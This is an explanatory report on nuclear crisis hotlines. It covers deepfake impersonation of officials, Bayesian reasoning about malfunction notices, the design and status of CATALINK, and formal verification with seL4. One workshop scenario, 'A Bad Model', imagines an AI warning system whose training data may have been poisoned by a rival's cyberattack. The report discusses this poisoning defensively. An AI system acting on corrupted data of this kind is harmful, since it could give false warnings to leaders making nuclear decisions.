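In June 2025 a European foreign minister received a text message from someone claiming to be Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Vandenbroeck, two other foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress also received it, with a voice memo that imitated Rubio. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the episode as an attempt to get Rubio's counterparts to share information. Signal's encryption hides a message from eavesdroppers, but it could not show whether the person behind the account was Rubio. A familiar voice is no longer decent evidence of who is calling.

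A dedicated terminal can make messages harder to forge. In CATALINK's design, leaders exchange secret keys in person beforehand, so a forger would have to steal a key rather than just imitate a voice. Even then, a valid key shows only that someone with access to it sent the message. That person might be a rogue officer or acting under duress. For such cases, the workshop proposed "distress codes" that an operator could use to warn that someone had compromised the system.

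Forged recordings can also reach a leader without passing through the terminal. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, in Foreign Affairs, Dumbacher (2025) points out that American officials checking a missile warning may consult foreign news and social media as well as satellite data, so a convincing fake video could make a false alarm look confirmed. Her examples include a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 video that led people to believe President Putin had declared full mobilisation. These forgeries reached the public, and neither is known to have changed a nuclear alert. They are therefore stronger evidence that the technique works than that it would fool a warning centre, although staff there have only minutes to check what they see.

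Dumbacher wants participants in crisis conference calls to consider only verified, unaltered data. She also calls for better crisis channels, though her claim that Washington and Beijing have no hotline overlooks their two telephone lines. For existing channels, it would help to have a rule that officers treat any recording of a foreign leader announcing or calling off an attack as unconfirmed until matching text arrives over the authenticated link. The supposed speaker's government could use the same link to disown a fake, but it could also disown a genuine threat it regrets.

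### Judging whether it is honest

On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British and French counterparts and told them that Ukraine might be preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Their governments jointly rejected the claim as false, and eleven days after the calls, international inspectors reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at the sites they had checked in Ukraine. An authentication system would not have stopped the calls, because they did come from Shoigu. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports the scholar Polina Sinovets's argument that the wider disinformation campaign, which she says also used deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO.

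To judge whether a message is honest, the receiver has to compare how likely an honest sender and an attacker would each be to send it. Suppose the receiver sees threatening activity and thinks there is an 80% chance of a malfunction and a 20% chance of an attack. Suppose also that a state with a real malfunction sends a notice 90% of the time, and an attacker sends a false one 50% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 800 malfunctions would produce 720 honest notices, and 200 attacks would produce 100 false ones. Receiving a notice therefore raises the chance of a malfunction from 80% to 720 in 820, or about 88%.

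If the notice contains evidence that an attacker would supply only 5% of the time, the 200 attacks produce 10 such notices, and the chance of a malfunction rises to 720 in 730, or about 99%. Such evidence is valuable even if honest senders can't always provide it. If they provided it in only 45% of malfunctions, the chance would still be 97%.

| What the receiver gets | How often a malfunction produces it | How often an attack produces it | Chance of malfunction, starting from 80% | Starting from 20% |
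|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 90% | 50% | 88% | 31% |
| Notice with evidence | 90% | 5% | 99% | 82% |
| No notice | 10% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| Plain notice from a state that seldom reports malfunctions | 10% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

These rates are all invented, but they illustrate why a government does itself real harm by failing to send a notice once two countries expect them from each other. A plain notice raises the starting figure of 80% by only 8 points, whereas silence lowers it by 36.

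In the last row, a state hardly ever reports its malfunctions, so a notice from it is evidence of an attack, because attackers would send most of the notices. Washington was silent about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If it had then sent its first notice during a crisis, Soviet officers would have had good reason to wonder why it was starting then. Routine notices of small faults in quiet years would make an important notice easier to believe.

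An honest notice can also be wrong. The sender's officers may sincerely report that the bombers are shutting down even though the order has not reached the crews. The receiver needs to check the facts as well as the sender's motive.

### Evidence an attacker would rarely supply

Evidence is useful here if an attacker would have to give up a lot to provide it. An unusual detail is not enough, because an attacker can read the published advice and add the detail to a false notice.

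| Evidence | How the receiver checks it | What it would cost an attacker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers shut down and their crews leave | Satellites and intercepted radio traffic | The aircraft are no longer ready and are easy to destroy | No satellite may be overhead |
| Flight path and aim point of a missile launched by mistake | Its own radar | The receiver has a better chance of shooting the missile down | An attacker might sacrifice one missile to hide others |
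| Radar track of the falling object that caused a false alarm | Its own record of the same object | A forged track would have to match data the attacker can't see | The track may reveal how good the radar is |
| The sender's leader stays with the receiver's ambassador | The ambassador reports in person | The leader is not in a shelter | It is slow to arrange, and the ambassador needs a working link |
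| The receiver's officers visit the base | They see it for themselves | They may discover attack preparations | It takes hours or days |

The CATALINK workshop suggested that a leader might send a radar image or flight-recorder data to show that an attack was an accident. Anyone can now forge a plausible image, so an image is proof only if the receiver can compare it with its own data. The sender should attach the unprocessed data and label anything that software has enhanced. Dumbacher notes that one American intelligence agency already labels the machine-generated content in its reports.

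Several pieces of evidence together may be weaker than they seem, because an attacker that has prepared one convincing fake has probably prepared others. The receiver therefore can't multiply the odds as if each piece were independent.

A government risks more with a public admission than a private one, because lying in public damages its standing with everyone. But governments may say more in private. In a joint statement with the Institute for Security and Technology, the European Leadership Network argues that leaders must be able to speak "clearly, confidently, and confidentially". After a malfunction, the sender could give the details privately and announce publicly only that an incident has occurred and is over.

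### What the receiver can do while unsure

The receiver should acknowledge the notice at once, in agreed wording that confirms only receipt. Without that wording, its officers may delay the reply for fear that it will look like acceptance. After replying, they can check sensors that do not depend on the sender and ask a question whose answer they can verify, such as the command aircraft's present heading.

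The receiver can call more analysts to their desks without anyone outside seeing. Sending bombers into the air protects them but is riskier, because the sender may see it and its faulty warning system may report it as an attack. If the receiver moves forces, it should send its own notice.

How long the receiver can wait depends on its plans. Leaders who do not have to decide whether to launch on warning may be able to wait days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Dumbacher argues that the United States should put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after being hit. This argument is persuasive for a country with missile submarines at sea, but less so for one whose few weapons might all be destroyed on the ground.

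Suppose a leader considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as losing some missiles by waiting. Launching then makes sense only if an attack is more than ten times as likely as a malfunction, a probability above about 91%. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 20% should wait even without a notice. In a severe crisis, the leader may start at 95%. At the rates given earlier, a plain notice lowers this to 91.3%, still just above the threshold, while a notice with strong evidence lowers it to 51%. Evidence is therefore most likely to change the decision when the two sides trust each other least.

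### Rehearsing both sides of the exchange

A form that nobody has practised using will probably fail in an emergency. The CATALINK workshop recommended a daily "ping" to show that the link works, and regular rehearsals that include senior decision-makers as well as their staff. It also noted that leaders would reserve the system for emergencies but need to use it often enough to feel comfortable with it.

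The UN planned a simulation in early 2025 for its cyber contact points to practise using the directory and clarify their roles, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. Organisers also need to keep records. UNIDIR (2023) found that secretariats that maintain such directories often had no data on whether members used them. Two nuclear rivals should at least time each step from the first doubt to when the other side's leader has read the notice. They could also have the receiving officers write down what they think the notice means and compare it with what the sender intended.

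Test messages can cause false alarms. The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both began with test data, so every practice notice needs a marking that no single fault can remove, such as the word "exercise" in every field.

The hard cases are the most worth rehearsing. In a workshop scenario called "A Bad Model", a NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian batteries in Kaliningrad, and Russia puts its forces on alert. An American AI system then reports a growing chance of a counterattack. While its engineers struggle to explain the alerts, intelligence from a private company suggests that a past Russian cyberattack may have corrupted the training data. Washington has to admit a real strike and also ask Russia about a warning that may be false, and that it suspects Russia of causing. It would need two notices using the sample form. The admission should go first,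 because the Russians already know that the missiles hit them.

Each government can also train its own officers to recognise deception. One team plays a state that either has a malfunction or is attacking, and another team has to decide which. Repeated games would replace some of the invented percentages above with measured ones. To be 95% confident that attackers supply a given piece of evidence less than 5% of the time, the organisers would need about 60 games in which an attacking team had the chance to supply it and none did. Even then, the figure would describe officers playing attackers, who give up no real military capability when they ground a bomber in the game.

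## Building a terminal and network that can be trusted

A malfunction notice is useless if it gets lost or if the officers who receive it suspect a hacker wrote it. The equipment for a crisis link must therefore meet four requirements. Messages must arrive even when an enemy is jamming radio signals or has destroyed part of the network. No third party must be able to forge or alter them. They must stay confidential, because leaders are unlikely to admit an embarrassing fault on a line that others can read. And each side must be able to use equipment that the other did not supply, since a rival's terminal might contain a hidden transmitter.

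### Where the requirements conflict

Sending a message by several routes makes it more likely to arrive, but also gives outsiders more chances to notice that two leaders are talking. The network can hide real messages by transmitting meaningless encrypted data all the time, but a radio station that never stops transmitting is easy to locate and attack. A login strict enough to keep out impostors also locks out a president who has lost his security key. If each country builds its own terminals, they are harder for a rival to sabotage, but a small difference between two designs could leave the terminals unable to read each other's messages.

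Jamming limits how much a link can carry. Shannon's law, a basic result in communication theory, gives the highest rate at which a noisy link can carry data reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. Suppose a jammer's noise is 100 times as strong as the signal in a band 10,000 hertz wide. The limit is then 10,000 × log₂(1.01), or about 144 bits per second. The sample malfunction notice has fewer than 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, so it could in theory get through in under a minute. A telephone call would fail because it needs about 2,400 bits per second even with heavy compression. Real radios fall short of Shannon's limit, but text can still be sent at a much lower rate than speech, so a last-resort link should be able to work with text alone.

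### How the 1963 link shared a cipher without sharing secrets

The Moscow–Washington link had to connect two governments that would not accept each other's secret equipment. The Americans sent Latin-alphabet teleprinters to Moscow, and the Soviets sent Cyrillic ones to Washington, so each side could print messages in the other's language. Both sides encrypted messages with machines that a Norwegian company already sold commercially.

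These machines combined each message with a tape of random characters called a one-time key. For example, if letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender encrypts T (19) with the random key letter K (10) by adding them to get 29, subtracting 26 because the total is past the end of the alphabet, and transmitting 3, which is D. The receiver, who has a copy of the tape, subtracts 10 from 3 and adds 26 because the result is negative, which gives 19, or T. An eavesdropper who sees D learns nothing, because every key letter was equally likely and D could stand for any letter. This holds only if the key is truly random, is as long as the message, and is never reused.

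Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. A tape of random characters reveals nothing about how a country designs its own ciphers. In *New White Paper*, a contributor to a cryptographers' mailing list says this is why the tapes were chosen, since neither government would have wanted to show the other its top-secret methods. This is informed opinion rather than a record of the negotiations, but it fits the arrangement.

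A one-time key does not stop forgery. Suppose an attacker controls the line and guesses that the message contains the phrase "we are not launching". He intercepts the D that stands for the last letter of "not", adds 3, and sends on G. The receiver subtracts the key and gets W, so the phrase reads "we are now launching", though the attacker never learned the key. A modern link needs a separate check that nobody has altered the text.

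The link was also physically fragile. A farmer in Finland reportedly once ploughed through its main cable, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

### One message through CATALINK

CATALINK is an attempt to meet the same requirements with modern equipment. The idea came from Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google. CATALINK has three parts: a small terminal called the Puck, a device called the Broker that chooses routes, and a worldwide relay network called the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS).

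Suppose Washington wants to send the sample notice to Moscow and Beijing at the same time, which no existing hotline can do. The leaders have already exchanged secret keys in person. An aide connects a keyboard and a screen to the Puck and switches it on. As it starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. The President logs in with a password and a small hardware key like those that protect email accounts, then chooses or types the notice and selects both recipients. The Puck must encrypt the notice twice because each rival has a different secret key.

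The Puck passes the encrypted text to the Broker, which looks for the quickest secure route. This might be the ordinary internet on a quiet day, or a fibre-optic cable, a satellite or a chain of radio relays in a war. The relays form a mesh, so if one fails, the others route the message around it. In each receiving capital, the network alerts the leader's staff, who start their own Puck, decrypt the message and translate it. The sender gets a read receipt only after they have done this. Without a receipt, Washington therefore can't tell whether the notice is lost or is waiting at a terminal that nobody has switched on.

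The Puck encrypts all data before sending it, so the designers do not have to trust the rest of the system as much as the Puck. The table shows what an attacker could do with each part.

| What the attacker controls | Read messages? | Forge messages? | Stop delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay in the ROCCS | No | No | Only on routes through that relay |
| The sender's Broker | No, but may learn when and to whom the leader writes | No | Yes |
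| A copy of the shared key | Yes, if he can also intercept them | Yes, if he can reach the network | No |
| The keyboard plugged into the Puck | Yes, as someone types them | Possibly, once the leader has logged in | Yes |

The Broker deserves more attention than it gets because every route begins there. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of surviving an attack, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one survives. If the Broker has an 80% chance of surviving, the chance of having a working route falls to 70%, and adding routes can't raise it above 80%. A second Broker in another building would probably help more than a fourth route.

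### What the keys protect

Grosse set out the encryption in his paper "Hotline Cryptography". In *Security Through Simplicity*, a podcast about the paper, Grosse (2020) says he wanted a system that could resist well-funded attackers and that sceptical rivals could review for themselves. The problem also arises between partners. He observes in the paper that officials who want to write securely to partners they don't fully trust sometimes use obsolete cipher machines, because losing one would do little harm.

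The Nautilus Institute describes the main encryption choices. Both ends of a link hold the same secret key, as in 1963, but the key is short and encrypts many messages. The baseline cipher is AES-256-GCM. AES is the cipher the US government adopted as a standard in 2001, 256 is the key length in bits, and GCM is a method that also detects changes to the message. The sender's Puck calculates a tag, a number usually 128 bits long, from the key and the encrypted text. The receiver's Puck repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker who changed "not" to "now" would also have to supply a matching tag, and a blind guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

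Ciphers of this kind can also protect an unencrypted part of the message, such as an address that the Broker has to read. But the tag doesn't show whether a message is new. An attacker could record a genuine notice and send it again a month later, so the receiver should check the message number and time.

GCM requires a different serial number for each message sent under the same key. If the terminal ever uses a number twice, an eavesdropper can compare the two messages and may be able to forge others. A Puck is switched off most of the time, so it has to store the last number it used in a way that survives a dead battery.

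Grosse chose shared secret keys partly because a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods now in common use, in which a person publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. Such a computer would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit shared key. Shared keys create a diplomatic problem, though, because Washington and Moscow both hold the key and either could write a message that appears to come from the other. The receiver can rely on the tag because it knows it didn't write the message itself, but nobody else can tell from the tag which side did. A government could therefore deny a real warning in public, or show its allies an invented one. A public-key signature would settle such disputes.

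The project's descriptions are inconsistent about whether officials would exchange public keys or shared keys. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the exchange to PGP, an email encryption program that normally uses public keys. If officials exchange public keys at a summit, they only have to make sure that nobody swaps one for another, but if they exchange shared keys, nobody else may ever see them.

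The number of shared keys also grows quickly as more states join. With a separate key for each direction, nine states would need 72 keys for their 36 pairs, and a tenth state would add 18. All nine leaders could exchange keys at one summit, but such a summit seems very unlikely.

The cipher is probably the part least likely to fail. Anthropic, an American AI company, recently announced an improved attack on the AES cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* points out that the attack needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, after the victim has encrypted 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text that the attacker chose. A terminal encrypting a million pieces a second would need about 10¹⁸ years to encrypt that many.

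### What exists in 2026

CATALINK is still a long way from the system its designers describe. In 2020 they estimated that a first Puck would take twelve months and cost $10–12 million. The network would cost another $18–22 million over two years as it grew from fewer than ten relays to 1,000, and would then start work with nine to fourteen countries. In *hotline*, the notes published with their code, the developers, writing as n2vi, call it a proof of concept that has "actually exchanged a few messages". They say it is far from ready for real use and want an international team to rebuild it professionally.

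The Institute for Security and Technology says it is developing a prototype Puck and network. It plans a hackathon and says it will invite outside experts (red teams) to try to break into the prototype, but it has not published results from either. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that engineers at a November 2024 workshop were still discussing which kinds of network the ROCCS should use. They also advised the institute to bring in technical experts from Russia and China.

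The Swiss and German foreign ministries provide money and political support, and in January 2025 they agreed to continue until about the end of 2027; the Institute for Security and Technology's *mesh networks* gives the term only as "through 2027". The institute held another workshop in Geneva in February 2026. It has briefed nuclear-armed states, but its public material does not name one that has committed to using CATALINK. Its own website calls the project a blueprint.

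The designers have always intended to use formal verification. Their 2020 plan was to use seL4 as the Puck's kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access, because seL4 comes with a proof that its code is correct. The Institute for Security and Technology's more recent *The CATALINK Brief* promises reliability through "theoretical mathematical proofs" for hardware as well as software, but it doesn't identify any proof or what it proves. The notes published with the code don't mention a verified component, and no public evidence shows that the prototype contains one.

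This is acceptable in an experiment. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge advise that software whose failure could cause harm should use cryptographic code that experts have audited and, preferably, formally verified. They also recommend putting a big warning label on experimental code posted to GitHub, which the CATALINK developers have in effect done.

### Whether simplicity protects it

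CATALINK's motto is "complexity is the enemy of security". *Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) reports that Gmail and Google's related services run on about two billion lines of code. Grosse thinks they are reasonably secure, but only because large teams keep finding and fixing faults, and partly through luck. With a crisis terminal, there may be no second chance after a break-in. He therefore wants something closer to a computer of the late 1970s, with no web browser and no files that can run a program when opened.

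The argument is sound within limits. Cutting a program's length can matter more than reviewing it a little better. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful reviewers still miss an average of one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines, scattered at random. The chance that a program contains no such flaw is then about 90% at 1,000 lines, 37% at 10,000 lines, and one in 22,000 at 100,000 lines.

The Puck's design is less simple than the motto suggests. The specification includes a gigabyte of memory, plus connections for a screen and a keyboard, and the designers may add images and voice. Each connection needs its own code. The keyboard also contains a chip that handles every letter before the Puck encrypts it.

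The institute overstates the benefit of simple code when it promises that users will know where any bugs may lie, because users who knew that would remove them. The keys provide most of CATALINK's protection against deepfakes, though the institute credits the simple code.

A simple terminal does not make the network simple. Grosse considers secrecy and protection against alteration "easy enough", but finds it harder to hide who is talking to whom and to keep attackers from blocking the link. Those problems fall mainly on the Broker and the ROCCS, where 1,000 relays using several kinds of radio can hardly be simple. A flaw there could stop the President's message from arriving, though it would not expose the message.

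Grosse wants a kernel that changes slowly enough for people to review it but quickly enough to fix newly discovered faults. In 2019 he favoured a tiny version of Linux or perhaps OpenBSD, both general-purpose systems without a full proof like seL4's. The later choice of seL4 reduces the need for emergency repairs to the kernel, but not to the programs that run on it.

### Whether rivals will trust open code

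The designers publish all their code so that Russian or Chinese engineers can look for hidden weaknesses themselves. They follow the example of the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US standards agency invited designs from anywhere and examined them in public, and a Belgian team won. The National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, reviewed the entries but did not submit one, to avoid raising suspicion.

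AES is of limited reassurance as an example, because the CATALINK designers decided not to require it. They wanted other countries to take part, and Russia and China have their own national ciphers. The plan lets each sender choose its preferred cipher. This avoids a dispute over which one to use but makes each terminal more complex, because a Puck must contain every cipher that its counterparts use. A Chinese terminal might have to run a Russian cipher, an American one and perhaps several more, and its builders would have to review them all.

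Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully, either. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in May 2026, six weeks after launching its Mythos cybersecurity model, Anthropic said researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. Those projects averaged about 23 vulnerabilities each, in code that anyone could have examined. CATALINK's designers foresaw part of the problem. Popular open-source programs improve because many people use them and report faults, but a hotline would have very few users.

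AI tools may strengthen the case for open code here. Each government could run its own model on the same few thousand lines and compare the results with its engineers' findings, without revealing its methods to a rival. Attackers could search the code too, but defenders have a fair chance of finding the flaws first if the program is short and rarely changes.

Grosse would go further and have rival militaries write the software together. He argues that leaders who doubt their communications may delegate nuclear decisions to local commanders, which makes an accidental launch more likely, so America has an interest in helping its adversaries build systems "that even we cannot hack into". The adversaries know that an intelligence service hoping to read their messages would probably disagree.

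### Whether states can build their own

Even perfect code is no protection if someone has tampered with the chip that runs it. Minnich (2020), in *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, argues that existing computers are compromised at so many levels that engineers need to start again from the individual logic gates. To address this risk, CATALINK's design would be published so that each state could obtain parts and manufacture the device through suppliers it trusts. The processor would follow RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use without permission.

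This should work for the United States or China, and an old factory would do because a text terminal doesn't need a fast chip. Pakistan and North Korea would find it harder. The Nautilus Institute suggests a neutral manufacturer that states could inspect, but rivals would have to agree on one. It also suggests starting with an FPGA, a chip whose buyer configures the circuits after purchase. A saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip will later handle the keys.

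Inspection has become somewhat easier. Andrew Huang, an American hardware designer, is selling a board with a "mostly open" RISC-V chip whose package lets strong infrared light through, according to the FOSSi Foundation (2026). An owner can photograph the circuits without destroying the chip. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on his blog bunniestudios, Huang explains that the pictures can't resolve individual bits of memory but can be used to estimate the most bits a block could contain. That helps an inspector rule out a large hidden store of malicious code, though a small change to the wiring could still escape notice.

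Separate manufacture also means that a fault in one country's chips won't affect every terminal. But Moscow's Puck decrypts Washington's messages, so a third country that breaks into it can read them, however well Washington built its own Puck. Separately built terminals also have to follow exactly the same rules. At the 2019 workshop, one expert proposed writing those rules as a mathematical specification that engineers could run and test, because it would mean the same thing in every language.

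### Lost keys, distant leaders and a neglected network

A thief who takes a Puck still needs the password and the hardware key. If he obtains the shared secret, he can send messages as the President, and he may be able to read messages he recorded earlier. Engineers can protect those earlier messages by having both terminals irreversibly scramble the secret after each message and erase the old version, but the terminals then have to stay synchronized.

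Losing a key is more awkward than having it copied. The designers call for agreed procedures to update the system and to add or remove users, but replacing a key requires another meeting in person, which nobody can arrange in the middle of a crisis. Governments could deposit spare keys in sealed packages at their embassies beforehand, much as they delivered the tapes after 1963. Spare keys can also be stolen, so ambassadors should be required to report a broken seal at once.

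The designers would have an aide carry the Puck wherever the leader goes, as one already carries the American President's war plans, so that the terminal is always nearby. The aide would also need a working connection to the Broker everywhere the President went. For malfunction notices, the limit on who may use the terminal is a more serious problem. The developers would reserve CATALINK for leaders and their official successors, since doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. But a duty officer who has two minutes to send a notice can't wait for the President to log in. The code's licence allows anyone to reuse it, so two governments could build a second pair of terminals for their duty officers, with separate keys that are valid only for agreed notices.

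The network is the least convincing part of the plan. The designers want relays that run all the time, so that engineers notice faults early. They rejected launching balloons or drones when a crisis begins, because equipment that nobody uses tends to fail when it is needed. They think relays on ships would face the fewest legal obstacles and survive best in a war. They point to mesh networks that kept working in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and in Manhattan after the attacks of September 2001.

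Those networks covered parts of a city. Two ships with antennas 30 metres above the water can reach each other directly over about 45 kilometres, so a chain across 5,000 kilometres of ocean would need more than a hundred ships, all in the right places. Longer radio waves travel much further but carry less data. The 2020 plan also considered Google's Loon balloons, which Google's parent company abandoned the following year. At the 2024 workshop, participants recommended studying satellite networks and named Starlink only as an example. Satellites can cover these distances, but an enemy may attack them early in a war.

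The ROCCS would belong to all its members, who would maintain it under prior agreements. Rivals would therefore have to keep paying for and repairing shared equipment through years of hostility. The Nautilus Institute mentions two possible models. One is a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches, which Washington and Moscow agreed in 2000 to build but never opened. The other is the worldwide network of 321 stations that monitors for nuclear tests. It has kept running through many political quarrels, but a permanent organisation runs it on a budget of more than $100 million a year.

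## How software is proved secure

A government can test the software in a crisis terminal for years without trying the one sequence of messages that lets an attacker in, because testing only samples a program's behaviour. If each message carries a 128-bit tag, trying every possible tag on a single message would take about 10²² years at a billion tags a second. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case at once, as a proof about triangles covers every triangle without anyone measuring them.

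Engineers first write a specification of what the program must and must not do. They then describe the program mathematically, prove that every step it can take preserves the property the specification requires, and have a computer check the proof.

### A receiver small enough to prove

For example, a terminal that receives notices from one counterpart may display a notice as authentic only if the notice's tag verifies under the counterpart's key and its counter is higher than the last one the terminal accepted. The sender raises the counter with every message to guard against replays.

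Write each notice as (c, m, t), for counter, text and tag, and let V(K, c, m, t) be true when the tag verifies for that counter and text under the key K. The tag has to cover the counter, or an attacker could simply put a higher number on an old notice. The terminal remembers one changing number, *last*. For the proof, the engineers also imagine a list H of every notice the terminal has ever displayed as authentic, in order. The program never stores this list, but it lets them state the property in one line:

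P: every notice in H satisfies V(K, c, m, t), and c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < …

The program has three operations:

- First start: H is empty and *last* is 0.
- Receive (c, m, t): if V(K, c, m, t) is true and c > *last*, set *last* to c and display the notice. Otherwise discard it.
- Restart after a power cut: set *last* to 0.

If P is true at the first start and no operation can make it false, it stays true after any number of operations in any order. But the engineers soon get stuck on Receive. The program compares c only with *last*, whereas P requires c to exceed every counter in H. They need another fact to connect the two:

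L: *last* ≥ every counter in H

They must now show that every operation preserves both P and L. A fact that stays true throughout is called an invariant, and finding the right one is often the hardest part of a proof.

| Operation | Do all tags in H verify? | Do the counters in H rise? | Is *last* ≥ every counter in H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start | Yes, H is empty | Yes, H is empty | Yes, H is empty |
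| Receive, notice discarded | Yes, nothing changes | Yes, nothing changes | Yes, nothing changes |
| Receive, notice displayed | Yes, the program has just checked the new tag | Yes, c > *last* ≥ every earlier counter | Yes, *last* is now c |
| Restart | Yes, H does not change | Yes, H does not change | No, *last* is 0 |

The restart displays nothing, so P is still true just afterwards. But if the terminal has already displayed notice 17, the engineers would have to prove that 0 ≥ 17, which is false. The failed proof points to a real attack. An attacker records notice 17, which reports that no one has ordered an attack, cuts the terminal's power a month later and sends the notice again. The tag is genuine and 17 is greater than 0, so the terminal displays the old reassurance as new.

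The repair is to keep the counter in permanent memory, reload it after a restart, and save each notice's number before displaying the notice. If the terminal displays notice 18 first, a power cut before the save leaves 17 in memory and L fails again. Saving first lets the proof succeed, though a power cut may then lose notice 18 before anyone reads it. In that case the sender gets no receipt and can resend the text as notice 19.

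A careful tester might have thought to cut the power, but the proof requires the engineers to consider that case, as long as their model includes restarts.

P is also incomplete, because a terminal that discards every notice satisfies it. The engineers need a further requirement, for example that a valid notice with a higher counter appears on the screen within a second while the power is on. Such gaps are easy to miss. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post by Gernot Heiser, whose research group built the seL4 kernel, gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose the specification requires the output to be in ascending order, to have the same length as the input and to contain only numbers from the input. A program that turned [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] would meet all three conditions, although the correct output is [0, 1, 1].

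### How a computer checks the proof

People make mistakes in long proofs, so engineers write them in a language that a computer can check. In a proof assistant, a person supplies the main steps and the program confirms that each one follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed so that people have to trust only a small part of it. Engineers can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept it for now, but the proof is complete only when no "sorry" remains.

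Automatic solvers need less help but handle simpler statements. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon runs one about a billion times a day to check security settings in its cloud storage. Once a person has supplied L, a solver could probably prove the receiver's table without any help. Heiser considers solvers much too limited for a system as complex as seL4.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

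The receiver's proof would guarantee nothing if another program on the terminal could overwrite *last*, so the kernel must prevent that. CATALINK's designers chose seL4, a kernel with only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the kernel leaves tasks such as running the network and storing files to separate programs.

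The central result, which the group completed on 29 July 2009, is functional correctness. It means that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does what its specification allows and nothing else. The proof works by induction, like the receiver's. Write s for a state of the C program, a for a state of the specification, and s ~ a when the two match:

if s ~ a and the C code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ with s′ ~ a′

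Proving that software meets its specification rules out whole types of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, because the specification does not allow them.

The specification could still describe an insecure kernel, so the group also proved three security properties of it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines integrity as preventing a program from changing data without authorisation, confidentiality as preventing it from learning information without authorisation, and availability as preventing it from interfering with other programs' access to resources.

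Suppose a terminal runs its network software, receiver and screen software as three separate programs. The designer lets the network software pass messages to the receiver but gives it no access to the receiver's memory or to the screen. An attacker who takes over the network software can then send the receiver rubbish, or nothing at all, but can't read the key, reset *last* or write a false notice on the screen. This protection depends on the designer setting the permissions correctly and on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

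A correct C program can still fail if a compiler mistranslates it into the binary code that the processor runs. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) mentions such an error by a popular compiler in a routine that programs use to call the kernel. For the kernel itself, the group built a tool that converts both the C code and the binary into a common form and uses automatic solvers to prove them equivalent, one short section at a time. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* explains that the work grows exponentially with the size of the numbers a processor handles, which made the proof much harder for 64-bit processors than for 32-bit ones.

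A buyer has to check which proofs exist for the terminal's exact processor and settings. The table combines the Foundation's list of verified versions with its newer announcements.

| Processor family | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
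| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The uncertain entry matters because CATALINK's terminal would use a RISC-V processor. Trustworthy Systems claims the binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V in its own project description, *The seL4 verification project*, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it only for one 32-bit Arm board. CATALINK's builders would need to run the tool on their own binary. All the proofs in the table apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

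The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. This is the developers' own claim, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, and outsiders have examined them. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems fixed in version 17, all of them in code that the proofs don't cover. Version 16 fixed a crash that also affected verified versions for 32-bit Arm, because the proofs had assumed without proving that certain memory operations were safe.

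CompCert, a compiler with its own functional correctness proof, provides similar evidence. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it with automatically generated programs. In the proved part, they found none of the errors that appeared in every other compiler they tested.

### What the seL4 proofs cost

The group wrote the first C version of seL4 in two weeks and spent two months debugging and testing it. Heiser (2009) estimated that the project took about 25 person-years, including 2 for the design, 10 for reusable tools and 12 for the proof, though he now gives 11 for the proof. The C code was about 8,500 lines long. Heiser has since corrected the often-quoted figure of 200,000 lines of proof to 165,000 written by hand, with a computer generating the rest. The total grew to more than a million lines as the group added features and processors.

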